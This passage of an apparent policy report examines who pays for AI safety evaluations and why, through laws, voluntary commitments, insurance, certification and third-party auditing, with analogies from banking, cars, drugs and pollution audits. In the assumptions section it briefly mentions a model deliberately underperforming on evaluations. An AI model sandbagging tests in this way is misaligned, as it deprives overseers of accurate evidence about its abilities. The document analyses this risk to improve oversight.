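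SB 53 lets developers decide how much to spend on evaluations. Its main requirements apply to companies with more than \$500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than $10^{26}$ operations. Such a company must publish a framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risks, and then follow it. With each new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, including the extent to which it used outside evaluators. If it assesses the risks of using its models internally, which is how the Hugging Face incident began, it must also regularly send summaries of those assessments to the state.

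SB 53 makes the voluntary promises in a company's published framework binding, but it also gives the company a reason to promise less. A company that promises ten weeks of testing and does one can be fined, but it would have complied if it had promised only one. It can also weaken its framework later if it publishes the change and explains why. But because frameworks are public, customers or legislators can compare a weak one with the others.

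The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to \$10 million for a first violation and \$30 million for later ones. Before the governor signed it in December, she and the legislature agreed on amendments that dropped the ban, cut the fines and brought the law close to California's. However, New York requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, while California usually allows 15 days.

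The American laws also cover only some kinds of evaluation. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than \$1 billion of damage, in a single incident. *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), the July text of a federal bill, uses the same numbers. A customer-service model that gives wrong answers about refunds won't cause harm on this scale, and neither will a model that discriminates against some of its users, so these laws give developers no new reason to test for such faults.

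### Proposals in Congress

The United States has no federal law of this kind. Hashim and colleagues compare three proposals that were before Congress in early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They would not override stronger state laws.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would make developers pay independent verification organisations, private bodies that check their safety work. It is the least prescriptive of the three and contains no binding federal safety standards. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, the July version required large developers to have an outside body certify that they had followed a framework of their choice, and required very large developers to also have a licensed verifier judge whether their safety practices were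 adequate. The amount of testing would depend heavily on how demanding the verifier was.

Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. The act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and would also use independent verifiers. A developer would have to pay for the evidence needed for approval and for any delay, but it would have much less reason to fear that a less careful rival would launch first.

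The draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release or internal use. This would move part of the testing cost to taxpayers, unless the final bill charges developers for it. Developers would still have to provide access and staff time, and to fix models that failed the government's safety standards. The draft would also make them liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

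The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes a bill that would let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow, or the inputs to developing them, and to maintain a set level of human oversight. The bill would also include civil penalties and emergency powers to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

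None of the three proposals, as Hashim and colleagues describe them, sets a minimum budget. A California bill, SB 27, introduced on December 7, would set minimum spending on safety and security and limit the share of computing power that goes to AI research and development, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*. He endorses the bill but says he would not have done so a year earlier, because he would have worried that it would be implemented poorly or too aggressively. A spending minimum would have the same weakness as a spending share.

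### Environmental review

The US National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 requires federal agencies to study the consequences of a decision but not to act on what they find. Before an agency builds or approves anything likely to affect the environment significantly, it must publish a detailed statement covering the expected effects and the alternatives, but it doesn't have to choose the least harmful one.

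The Supreme Court made this clear in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), a case about a proposed ski resort in Washington State. The Court wrote that the Act "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". It explained that the Forest Service could have approved the resort even if it expected the whole local herd of mule deer to be lost, as long as it had followed the procedure.

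Environmentalists therefore criticise the Act as weak, and builders complain that it is slow. The White House Council on Environmental Quality found that statements completed between 2010 and 2018 took four and a half years on average. Many ran to hundreds of pages. Opponents of a project can sue over something the statement left out, but not over a bad choice by the agency, so agencies have a reason to put everything in.

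The environmental review for an 88-mile railway in Utah ran to more than 3,600 pages, and an appeals court still found its coverage of oil drilling and refining elsewhere inadequate. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in 2025 and told judges to defer more to agencies. In 2023, Congress had already limited most environmental impact statements to 150 pages and set a two-year deadline.

Defenders of the Act reply that agencies often improve a project while studying it, or because they know the public will read the result. This is plausible, and it would make the review valuable even without a duty to act on its findings. The effect is hard to measure, though, because nobody sees the plan the agency would have chosen without the review.

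Like environmental review, SB 53 requires developers to disclose their assessments but not to hold back a risky model. Only the state's attorney general can seek fines under SB 53, so it is less likely to produce thousands of pages, but a developer with a thin assessment also has less to fear from critics. How much the law achieves will depend heavily on California's officials, and in *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects their choices to affect AI governance elsewhere in the country and abroad.

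### Bank stress tests

Bank regulators attach consequences to the results of their tests. In 2009, during the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve and other agencies estimated how much the 19 largest American bank holding companies would lose in a deeper recession. The agencies told ten of the companies to raise a total of about \$75 billion in capital. In 2010, Congress passed a law requiring regular stress tests.

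The Federal Reserve now uses each large bank's estimated losses to help set how much capital the bank must hold. A bank that falls short faces limits on dividends, share buybacks and bonuses, so a bad result can cost both the bank and its managers money. This is relevant to the product manager whose bonus depends on an early launch.

The regulator could also punish poor testing. In 2014 the Federal Reserve rejected Citigroup's plan to pay more to its shareholders, although the bank had enough capital to pass the numerical test. The Fed objected to how Citigroup estimated its own losses. The bank put the cost of improving its stress-test work at about \$180 million for the second half of that year, and it passed in 2015. SB 53 would give California no comparable way to make a developer spend more if the attorney general found that its evaluations were poor but matched its published framework.

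Citigroup's bill also shows how expensive such a system can be. Regulators have to pay for their own economists, data and models too. An AI regulator that wanted to check developers' results would need people who understand frontier models, and most of those people work for the developers.

For years, the Federal Reserve kept the details of its stress-test models secret, partly to stop banks from adjusting their holdings to do well on the test without becoming safer. Banking groups sued in December 2024, arguing that the process was not open enough, and in October 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed publishing its models. AI regulators would face the same conflict. A secret test is harder to train for, as in Truong and colleagues' model, but a company whose launch is blocked because of a secret test has good reason to demand to see it.

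An AI regulator would also find it harder to decide what should follow from a result. A stress test produces a loss in dollars, and a bank regulator can require enough capital to cover it. A score on a hacking benchmark does not correspond to a particular safeguard, so an AI regulator would have to specify safeguards for each level of ability, as OpenAI did for itself with its Critical threshold.

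### Making developers justify their tests

The most common objection to these laws is that developers will do only the minimum needed to comply. One reply is to make developers justify the tests they choose. Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart propose in *Declare and Justify* (2024) that developers publish the assumptions behind their evaluations and their reasons for believing them, and that outside experts review both.

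Suppose a developer tests its model on practice hacking tasks, the model fails them, and the developer concludes that the model can't attack a hospital. This conclusion depends on three assumptions. The first is that the evaluators thought of every way the model could carry out an attack. The second is that a model that fails the practice tasks can't succeed in a real attack by a route the tasks don't cover. The third is that the evaluators brought out the model's full ability. They may not have if they lacked a technique that others will find later, or if the model deliberately did badly.

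Barnett and Thiergart list seven further assumptions that a developer makes when it uses today's tests to predict what future models will be able to do. One is that warning signs will appear well before the dangerous ability does. If a model needed only 20% more training to go from the first sign to the full ability, a developer that tested it after each 50% increase in training could miss the warning.

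Under this proposal, the legislature doesn't have to specify how many tests a developer must run. The developer has to pay for enough evidence to support its conclusion, and a \$50,000 test that never raises an alarm wouldn't help it do that. The proposal also makes it harder for developers to present many easy trials as sufficient evidence.

Developers can't currently justify many of these assumptions. Barnett and Thiergart think developers might be able to justify assumptions about deliberate misuse of existing models, because evaluators can try to match what human attackers know. They see no clear way to justify assumptions about AI systems that act on their own, because a system might find methods that no human has considered. They would still have regulators stop development when the justification is inadequate.

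For the most capable models, a strict version of this rule could therefore amount to a ban. People who think the danger is great will say the rule is working properly, while others will object that no developer can meet it. A legislature that didn't want to go that far could require the justifications and the expert reviews but let the regulator decide whether to stop the model. Barnett and Thiergart also think developers should probably run evaluations whose assumptions they can't justify, because the results are still useful, but should not present the results as proof of safety.

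### Small developers

Much of the cost of complying with a law doesn't depend on a company's size. If the paperwork, audits and required tests cost \$2 million a year, that is 0.4% of revenue for a company that earns \$500 million and 20% for one that earns \$10 million. A law meant to increase testing could then drive small developers out of the market and leave the large ones with less competition.

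Legislators usually respond with a threshold. A June 2026 federal draft, the forerunner of the FRONTIER Act, covered only developers with more than \$50 million in revenue, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. SB 53 and the RAISE Act use their \$500 million revenue threshold only to decide which developers face the heavier duties. A statement from the office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, who sponsored the July version of the FRONTIER Act, praises the bill for basing coverage on AI research and development spending. Spending seems better than revenue for catching a well-funded laboratory that has a powerful model but few customers.

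Thresholds can also exempt companies that should be tested. In 2018, Congress raised the size at which American banks automatically faced the Federal Reserve's annual stress tests. Silicon Valley Bank, which had about \$209 billion in assets, was due to take its first one in 2024. It failed in March 2023. An AI developer could similarly build a dangerous model while still below the threshold, especially as training gets cheaper. One remedy would be to require a quick, inexpensive test from smaller developers and impose the full duties only on those whose models show a dangerous ability.

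### Outdated tests and slower products

The test might not have saved Silicon Valley Bank anyway. The bank got into trouble because interest rates rose, while the severe scenario the Federal Reserve used in 2022 assumed they would fall. A required test can easily test for the wrong danger, and AI changes much faster than banking.

According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the EU was already working on its AI Act when generative models became popular and had to hurry to cover them. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start only 18 months after it became law. GPT-6.2 Astra replaced GPT-6 Astra as OpenAI's best public model within months, so a test written into that law could be several generations out of date before anyone had to run it.

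Legislators can avoid some of this by requiring evaluation in law and leaving the choice of tests to someone else. The EU's requirement to follow the state of the art does this, and officials can revise the Code more easily than the Act. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that supports independent verification, argues for competing verifiers who are accountable for real outcomes. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, defends private verifiers by arguing that the necessary tests don't exist yet and that nobody can say when a system has been tested enough.

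The missing tests are a good reason not to write a fixed list of tests into law, but a weaker reason to rely on private verifiers, who don't have them either. Bengio and colleagues describe a wider dilemma, in which governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, and those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. A law that expires after a few years unless the legislature renews it would reduce the risk of entrenchment, although companies might then put off investing in the tests.

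Required testing can also delay useful products. Suppose customers would gain \$5 million a week from the model in the worked example, beyond what they pay for it, and the \$10 million test delays the launch by two weeks. Before subtracting the test's price and the losses from delay, the test is worth \$18.92 million to society compared with an untested release. But the test costs \$10 million and customers lose another \$10 million by waiting, so society is \$1.08 million worse off overall. With a one-week delay, society would be \$3.92 million better off.

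A regulator should therefore consider how long testing would delay a release when deciding what to require, and try to shorten that delay. It could let developers run most of the tests during training, or allow a limited release while testing continues, as happened with GPT-5.6, so that some customers benefit earlier. But neither approach protects outsiders from a model that causes harm during training or when the first few users use it.

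## Commitments, reputation and rewards

A developer may run a test that no law requires because its customers, investors or staff expect it to. Such an expectation is a norm if ignoring it would hurt the developer's reputation. Reputation affects a developer's budget only when people act on it, for instance when a hospital buys from another company or an engineer leaves for a rival.

Take the \$10 million test again, which the developer would lose \$7.08 million by running. Suppose it has publicly promised to run the test. If outsiders would notice a broken promise with probability $d$, and the company would then lose $L$ in business, staff and investment, it keeps the promise when

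$$dL > 7.08$$

in millions of dollars. The condition looks like the one for a fine, but no legislature sets $L$. If outsiders have a 90% chance of noticing, a loss of about \$7.9 million is enough to make the company test. If they have a 10% chance, the loss has to exceed \$70.8 million.

The loss also depends on what rivals do. Suppose outsiders have a 50% chance of noticing that a developer skipped the test. If rivals run the test, disappointed customers can switch to them, and the developer loses \$20 million if it is caught. Its expected loss is \$10 million, so it runs the test. If rivals have skipped the test too, customers have nowhere better to go, and the loss might be only \$5 million. The expected loss is then \$2.5 million, so the developer skips the test. A norm of testing can hold for years while everyone follows it, then collapse quickly once some developers stop.

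### Promises about testing

In July 2023, seven American companies made voluntary safety commitments at the White House. They promised security testing "carried out in part by independent experts", but O'Brien and Miller noted at the time that the commitments gave no detail on who would do the auditing or hold the companies to account. Eight more companies joined in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

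*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) later scored these companies and Apple, which joined in 2024, on their public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, while the average was just over 50%. A company that kept a promise but didn't disclose it would have scored badly, so the study measures visible compliance, though people can only hold companies to a norm based on what they can see.

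Companies have also published their own safety frameworks, most of which set no minimum for money, staff or hours. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests of new models from months to days. OpenAI's framework had set no minimum time, so critics who thought the cut unwise couldn't say it broke a promise.

Anthropic's first framework, from September 2023, was more precise. The company promised to test for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods) and at least every three months. A year later it reported that it had finished one set of evaluations three days late, and that standard techniques might have slightly improved the model's performance in some tests. It also lengthened the interval to six months. The delay did no obvious harm, but it counted as a missed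 commitment only because the company had promised a specific interval instead of promising to test "regularly".

A company can dispute that it broke a promise if the promise is loosely worded. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Google, promised to be open about how they assess their models and whether outsiders take part. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the model's first safety document about three weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its promise. Google, which had called the first release "experimental", maintained that it was meeting its commitments. There is no sign that Google lost customers or changed its testing budget because of the delay.

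### The 20% pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI made an unusually specific pledge to give a new superalignment team 20% of its computing power over four years. The team would mostly do research, although the plan included testing whether its methods worked.

Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune in May 2024 that the team had never received anything close to 20%. His sources said that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power, and had never made clear how it would calculate the 20% or whether the team would get it in equal yearly parts. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, had resigned a few days earlier. He wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team.

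OpenAI pledged the team 20% of its computing power, but only people inside the company could see whether it was keeping the pledge. The pledge covered only computing power secured by mid-2023, so even if OpenAI had kept it in full, the team's share of the total would have shrunk as the company added chips. If OpenAI had secured 100 chips by then, the team was due 20. If OpenAI had then doubled its chips every year, those 20 would have been 10% of the total after one year and 2.5% after three.

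The breach did hurt OpenAI, since Leike went to work for Anthropic within weeks. Staff can punish a broken commitment more effectively than customers can, because they know what the company is spending and a rival will usually hire them. But they can only do this by leaving, and afterwards they can no longer see what the company does.

### The White House Accord and the Paris Call

The largest recent commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Companies should monitor what their models can do and how they behave, during training and use. An internal team should check that these controls work, an external auditor or evaluator should check this independently,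 and a committee of independent directors should oversee everyone involved.

The accord creates no legal duties and sets no budget, number of tests or audit length. Trump called it "morally binding". Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, notes that the administration announced no way to enforce it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, calls it deliberately light-touch and reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it only "a start".

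In early December, the companies agreed to some deadlines. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each will form an internal team and hire an auditor by December 31, and have minimum internal standards for its controls by January 31, 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The promise about directors is weaker still, because a company that tries and fails to meet it has technically kept its word. In the White House statement, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies "will aim to have" a board committee review their compliance by the end of January.

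Journalists can easily find out in January whether each company has named an auditor, but they'll have much more trouble finding out whether the auditor did anything useful. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who may audit, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. One company could therefore meet the commitment by paying \$2 million for three months of testing by specialists, and another by paying \$100,000 for an auditor to spend a week reading its policy documents.

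*I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), a commentary by an auditor, argues that a credible market protects careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. The auditor and Desai, whose firm sells AI audits, would both benefit from stricter rules, but they are probably right. If a buyer gets the same credit for a cheaper audit, the \$2 million one will lose most of its customers.

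It is also unclear how much of this the companies would have done without the accord. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the signatories already followed several of its practices. Anthropic had chosen the consulting company Accenture for outside safety evaluations at least ten days before the signing (Chen, 2026, *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations*). The accord may matter more to signatories that had no outside auditor, and it will be clear which ones those are at the December deadline.

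Some breaches become public only through leaks. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported on internal OpenAI emails. According to Duball, they showed that executives had called for faster testing of models, and that the testing then went ahead without appropriate security checks, months before the Hugging Face incident. The public learned of this after the incident, but an auditor with access to the emails at the time could have raised the alarm before the damage was done.

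The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on November 9. Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, signed it (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). They promised outside testing "where appropriate", which leaves each company to decide when to test. They also promised shutdown mechanisms and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. President Macron said that participants in the Paris talks had backed independent public assessments of advanced models, according to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the Call is too weak.

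| Commitment | Promise about testing | Amount | How outsiders could notice a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023 | Security tests, partly by independent experts | None | From what companies publish |
| Anthropic's framework, 2023 | Tests at set points during development | Every fourfold increase in compute and every three months | If the company reports a missed date |
| OpenAI's superalignment pledge, 2023 | Computing power for one research team | 20% of what it had secured, over four years | Through staff |
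| White House Accord, 2026 | Internal monitoring and an outside auditor | None | If a company names no auditor; otherwise mostly through leaks |
| Paris Call, 2026 | Outside tests "where appropriate" | None | Hardly at all |

The two agreements of 2026 also cover different companies. OpenAI and Anthropic signed both, Google and Meta signed only the accord, and Microsoft signed only the Paris Call. Neither agreement covers the Chinese developers. A signatory that tests thoroughly can still lose customers to a company that promised nothing. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, quoted by Duball, concludes that only liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers will reduce the harm.

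Even a weak promise can make a law easier to pass. The accord leaves open the possibility of turning its measures into law later, and legislators will find it easier to require something that six large companies have already agreed to do. California did much the same when it made companies follow their own published frameworks.

### Publishing how much testing cost

Outsiders would notice more breaches if developers routinely published how much they tested. Suppose two start-ups both tell a hospital that their agent made no dangerous mistakes in testing. One ran 300 trials for \$552, and the other ran 30,000 for \$55,200, so its upper bound on the failure rate is 100 times lower. If neither reports the number of trials, the hospital cannot tell that the second start-up spent \$54,648 more on testing or that its claim is better supported.

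Researchers don't yet make a habit of disclosure either. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) audited papers on agent benchmarks and found that they disclosed almost nothing about inference cost, the cost of running the model to produce its answers. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) cite this audit in *Autonomous Research Agents* and describe a similar gap among AI systems that do research. Of the 24 working systems they examined, 83% came with published code, but only 38% came with the random seeds or run records needed to reproduce a result.

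Without the cost, a score can mislead. Suppose an agent solves 40% of tasks at \$1 per attempt. Its maker lets it try each task five times and keeps any attempt that works. If the attempts are independent, the agent now solves

$$1 - 0.6^5 \approx 92\%$$

of tasks, at up to \$5 each. A leaderboard that shows only accuracy would place it far above a rival that solves 60% on the first attempt for \$1. The maker has bought a better position with computing power, and a customer who can afford one attempt per task will get 40%.

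The extra spending may not even improve accuracy. According to the Hugging Face article, making models reason for longer lowered their accuracy in most runs on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. In a separate comparison of six leading agents on 300 business tasks, the most accurate set-ups cost 4.4 to 10.8 times as much as cheaper ones that worked about as well. Leaderboards can show this waste by plotting accuracy against cost, as the Holistic Agent Leaderboard does, but most still don't.

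Research conferences could do a lot to make disclosing resources a habit, because researchers need them to accept their papers. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, requires authors to complete a checklist, including a question about the computing resources their experiments used. Answering "no" doesn't lead to automatic rejection, but reviewers see the answer. A commercial developer has no such gatekeeper, and it may not want rivals to know its costs.

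A published cost, like a spending share, measures effort rather than what the developer learned. A reporting norm should therefore prioritize the number of trials, the kinds of cases and the failures over the cost.

### Crash ratings

Car makers had to meet legal crash standards from the late 1960s, but buyers could learn from these only that a car had passed. Since 1979, the US government has also crashed new cars into a wall at 35 miles per hour, 5 mph faster than the standard then required, and published the results so that buyers can compare models. In 1995, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which car insurers fund, began rating cars in a harder test where only part of the front hits the barrier. Insurers pay for many crash injuries, so safer cars save them money.

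According to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), drivers of cars with its top rating in one of its frontal crash tests are 46% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars with its lowest rating. Some of this may reflect other differences between the cars. But the way carmakers respond to new tests is good evidence that ratings change what they spend money on. In 2012, the IIHS introduced a test in which only a quarter of the car's front, on the driver's side, hits a barrier at 40 miles per hour. Only three of the first 11 luxury cars tested did well. Carmakers then redesigned many models, and good ratings became common.

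Carmakers did not always redesign both sides. In 2016, the IIHS ran the same test on the passenger side of seven small SUVs that had top ratings on the driver's side, and only one did equally well. Truong and colleagues model this problem, in which a developer works on little besides what it knows will be tested. The IIHS responded by rating the passenger side too.

Ratings have also made companies pay for tests. For some of its established ratings, the IIHS lets carmakers run the crash tests themselves and submit the data, then repeats a sample of the tests to check the results. The IIHS therefore pays only for the checks, and carmakers that want the rating pay for the rest. An AI rating body with a small budget could do the same if it repeated enough tests to make cheating risky.

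Car safety is an easier case than most AI risks because the buyer of a safe car is usually inside it. Pedestrians have no say in which cars other people buy, and American ratings long concentrated on people in the car. Euro NCAP, the European rating programme, tested pedestrian protection from its start in 1997, but gave it a separate score that buyers could ignore. In 2009 it combined the scores, so a car that protected pedestrians poorly could no longer get five stars. Buyers who wanted a five-star car for their own safety then also paid for protecting pedestrians.

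An AI rating could do the same by withholding its top grade from a reliable model whose developer hadn't tested whether it helps people attack hospitals. The closest existing example is probably the AI Safety Index, in which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, grades companies on their safety practices. Anthropic got the best grade in the summer 2025 edition, a C+. The grades rest largely on what companies disclose, and a business choosing a customer-service model has little reason to consult them.

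### Six more months without competitors

Doctors long gave children medicines that companies had tested only on adults. Testing them on children costs money and adds few sales, since doctors prescribe the drugs anyway. In 1997, Congress offered drug makers a reward for doing these tests. If the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks for studies in children and the company carries them out as requested, it gets six more months in which cheaper copies can't compete. The extension covers all sales of the drug, including those to adults.

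The company gets the extra months even if the studies show that the drug doesn't work in children, so it has no reason to avoid bad news. A crash rating, by contrast, rewards a good result, so a carmaker may prefer not to find out how its car does in a crash that nobody rates.

In 2001 the FDA told Congress that the reward had done more to generate research on medicines for children than any other measure. It also paid some companies far more than their studies cost. Li and colleagues (2007), in the medical journal JAMA, examined nine drugs that earned the extra months between 2002 and 2004. The median cost of the studies was about \$12 million, and the median net return was about \$134 million. Net returns ranged from a loss of \$8.9 million to a gain of \$507.9 million, and the highest ratio of net return to cost was nearly 74 to 1.

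Critics say the public overpays, because patients and insurers must keep buying the expensive version of the drug for another six months. A later study by Sinha and colleagues (2018) supports them. For drugs that earned the extension between 2007 and 2012, it found a median cost of \$36.4 million and a median net return of \$176 million.

The overpayment comes from tying the reward to sales. Suppose two drugs each need \$12 million of studies. If six more months are worth \$500 million to the maker of the first and \$5 million to the maker of the second, the first company gets more than 40 times what it needed and the second won't do the studies, even if more children take its drug. A company gets no reward for studying a drug whose patent has already expired. Defenders can reply that the government didn't need to find money in its budget or work out what each study should cost, and that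 many of the studies would otherwise not exist.

For the \$10 million AI test, any reward above \$7.08 million would be enough. Society gains about \$8.9 million from the test compared with an untested release, whatever the size of the reward, because the reward only transfers money between groups. But copying the drug reward of six months without competitors would make little sense. Six months is most of a frontier model's commercial life, and keeping competitors out for that long would hurt customers much more than the test helped them. It would be worth having an outside body specify the test, as with drugs, and paying the developer for doing it properly, whatever the result.

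### Purchasing rules, certificates and insurance

A large buyer can reward testing without any new law. Suppose a government will buy only models that have been through the \$10 million test, and the contract would bring the developer \$30 million in profit. The developer will run the test if it has at least a 24% chance of winning the contract. In April 2025, the US Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI, such as systems that affect people's rights or safety, before using it. Agencies had a year to comply, and senior officials could grant waivers. Because the duty falls on agencies, it increases developers' spending only if agencies demand the evidence from their suppliers.

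Private buyers mostly rely on certificates, because few of them can test a model themselves. Business customers already ask software suppliers for a SOC 2 report, in which an accountant examines how a company protects data. According to Desai, the American accountants' professional body and the start-up AIUC now offer this examination together with AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents that includes technical tests every quarter. A company has to pay for these tests to keep its certificate, and the requirement is more specific than anything in the White House Accord. Deutscher reports that AIUC developed the standard with several AI companies and more than 250 executives from large businesses. They know what buyers want, but they don't represent outsiders whom an agent might harm.

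Certification can also exclude the smaller developers it should help. Desai warns that they won't take part if the process is too expensive. And if several bodies offer certificates that customers can't tell apart, developers will tend to choose the easiest one to get.

Insurers have a more direct reason to care about test quality, since they lose money if a certified agent fails. In 2025, the Canadian company Armilla began offering cover through Lloyd's of London for losses when an AI system performs worse than expected. For example, the policy could pay if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%. The insurer has to know the starting accuracy, so somebody has to run a proper evaluation before the policy starts. ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, ran tests to get insurance for them. In February 2026, it announced that it had insured the agents after an AIUC-1 certification involving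 more than 5,000 simulated attacks. Even if an agent resisted all 5,000, this would show only that such attacks succeed less than about once in 1,700 attempts.

The worked example shows how much testing an insurer's discount could pay for. Without the test, the developer has a 5% chance of losing \$100 million, so a fair premium is \$5 million. If the developer runs the imperfect test and hardens the model after an alarm, the chance falls to 1% and the premium to \$1 million. The developer saves \$4 million in premiums and spends an average of \$1.08 million on hardening, so the test is worth \$2.92 million to it, the same as without insurance. Because the insurer covers only what the developer would have to pay, it has no reason to offer a discount for preventing the other \$400 million of harm.

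Insurance helps more when a developer misjudges its risk. If the developer thinks the chance of a flaw is 1%, it sees no value in the test. An insurer that knows the chance is 5% will quote a premium \$4 million lower if the developer runs the test, so the developer can see the benefit before anything goes wrong. But the insurer has to know the risk, and many insurers don't think they do. In late 2025, several large American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. A company without cover gets no discount for testing, although it bears its own losses.

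No developer seems to have published what it spent on tests before and after getting a certificate, an insurance policy or a government contract. The car and drug industries show that rewards can make companies pay for tests. For AI, the evidence so far is a few certificates, one kind of insurance policy and some newly hired auditors.

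## Who pays outside evaluators

Developers are now hiring auditors, and whoever pays these auditors can influence how much they test and what they report. The money can come from the developer, donors, taxpayers, or a pool that developers have to pay into but don't control.

### The developer as client

Developers have more money than anyone else with an interest in the tests, so the simplest arrangement is for them to hire the evaluator. But a developer acting in its own interest will pay an outside firm no more than the test is worth to it. In the worked example, the test is worth \$2.92 million to the developer and costs \$10 million, so the developer still won't buy it unless a law, a customer or a public promise requires it.

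An outside evaluator's honesty depends partly on why the developer wants the report. A developer deciding whether to release a model wants an accurate report, because a missed flaw would cost it \$80 million. But the evaluator knows that a developer who needs a report to show to a regulator or customer wants a favorable one.

Suppose an evaluator earns \$2 million a year from a developer and hopes to keep the contract for five more years. If an unfavorable report raises the chance of losing the contract by 30 percentage points, writing it costs the evaluator an average of \$3 million in revenue. The evaluator may still write it, out of principle or because other clients value its reputation, but it has a reason to soften the report.

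OpenAI describes its independent outside testing as open-ended work in which teams use their own methods, though the company still chooses which teams to invite back.

### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on what happens when a company chooses and pays its own auditor comes from factories in India. From 1996, the state of Gujarat required highly polluting plants to have an outside auditor measure their emissions every year and report to the state regulator. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested an alternative to letting plants choose and pay their auditors.

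The experiment ran in 2009 and 2010 and covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half of the plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and used a central fund to pay them a fixed fee high enough to cover proper measurements. Staff from engineering colleges then did what the researchers call back-checks, repeating a random sample of the auditors' readings. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how accurate their readings were.

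Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke, but back-checks showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit.

The regulator learned almost nothing from these reports. Auditors reported 7 of every 100 plants as over the limit. If all 7 really were, then so were 52 of the 93 plants with clean reports. A plant with a clean report therefore had a 56% chance of being over the limit, compared with 59% for all plants.

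With random assignment, central payment and back-checks, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from selecting more honest auditors. Plants in the new system also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters.

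The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much each change contributed. Paying from a central fund might have achieved little if nobody had checked the readings.

More testing alone doesn't have the same effect. In a separate experiment in Gujarat, published in 2018 as *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, the same four economists roughly doubled how often the regulator inspected some plants. Pollution hardly fell, because the extra inspections mostly found violations too small for the regulator to punish.

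### What carries over to AI

The incentive to please a client doesn't depend on what the auditor measures, so that part of the result probably applies to AI. The regulator's power to enforce probably matters for AI too. Plants had a reason to pollute less because the regulator could order them to close, while an honest report on an AI model may lead only to bad publicity.

Back-checks would work well for some AI tests. If an evaluator ran the hospital agent through 30,000 trials at \$1.84 each, a second team could repeat a random fifth of them for about \$11,000. But many of the most important assessments have no single measurement to repeat. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations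 were unsure how to combine it, so a different conclusion from a second team wouldn't show that METR had been dishonest.

Random assignment is also harder for AI than it was in Gujarat, which had hundreds of plants and many auditors doing the same job. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, and the evaluators specialise. Choosing at random between a group that studies biological weapons and one that studies deception would often assign a group without the right expertise.

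The largest difference between pollution auditors and AI evaluators is what they need from the company. Once inside a plant, a pollution auditor can sample the chimney with his own equipment, but an AI evaluator often needs the developer's computers, unreleased models and engineers, none of which a central fund can supply.

### A pool that developers don't control

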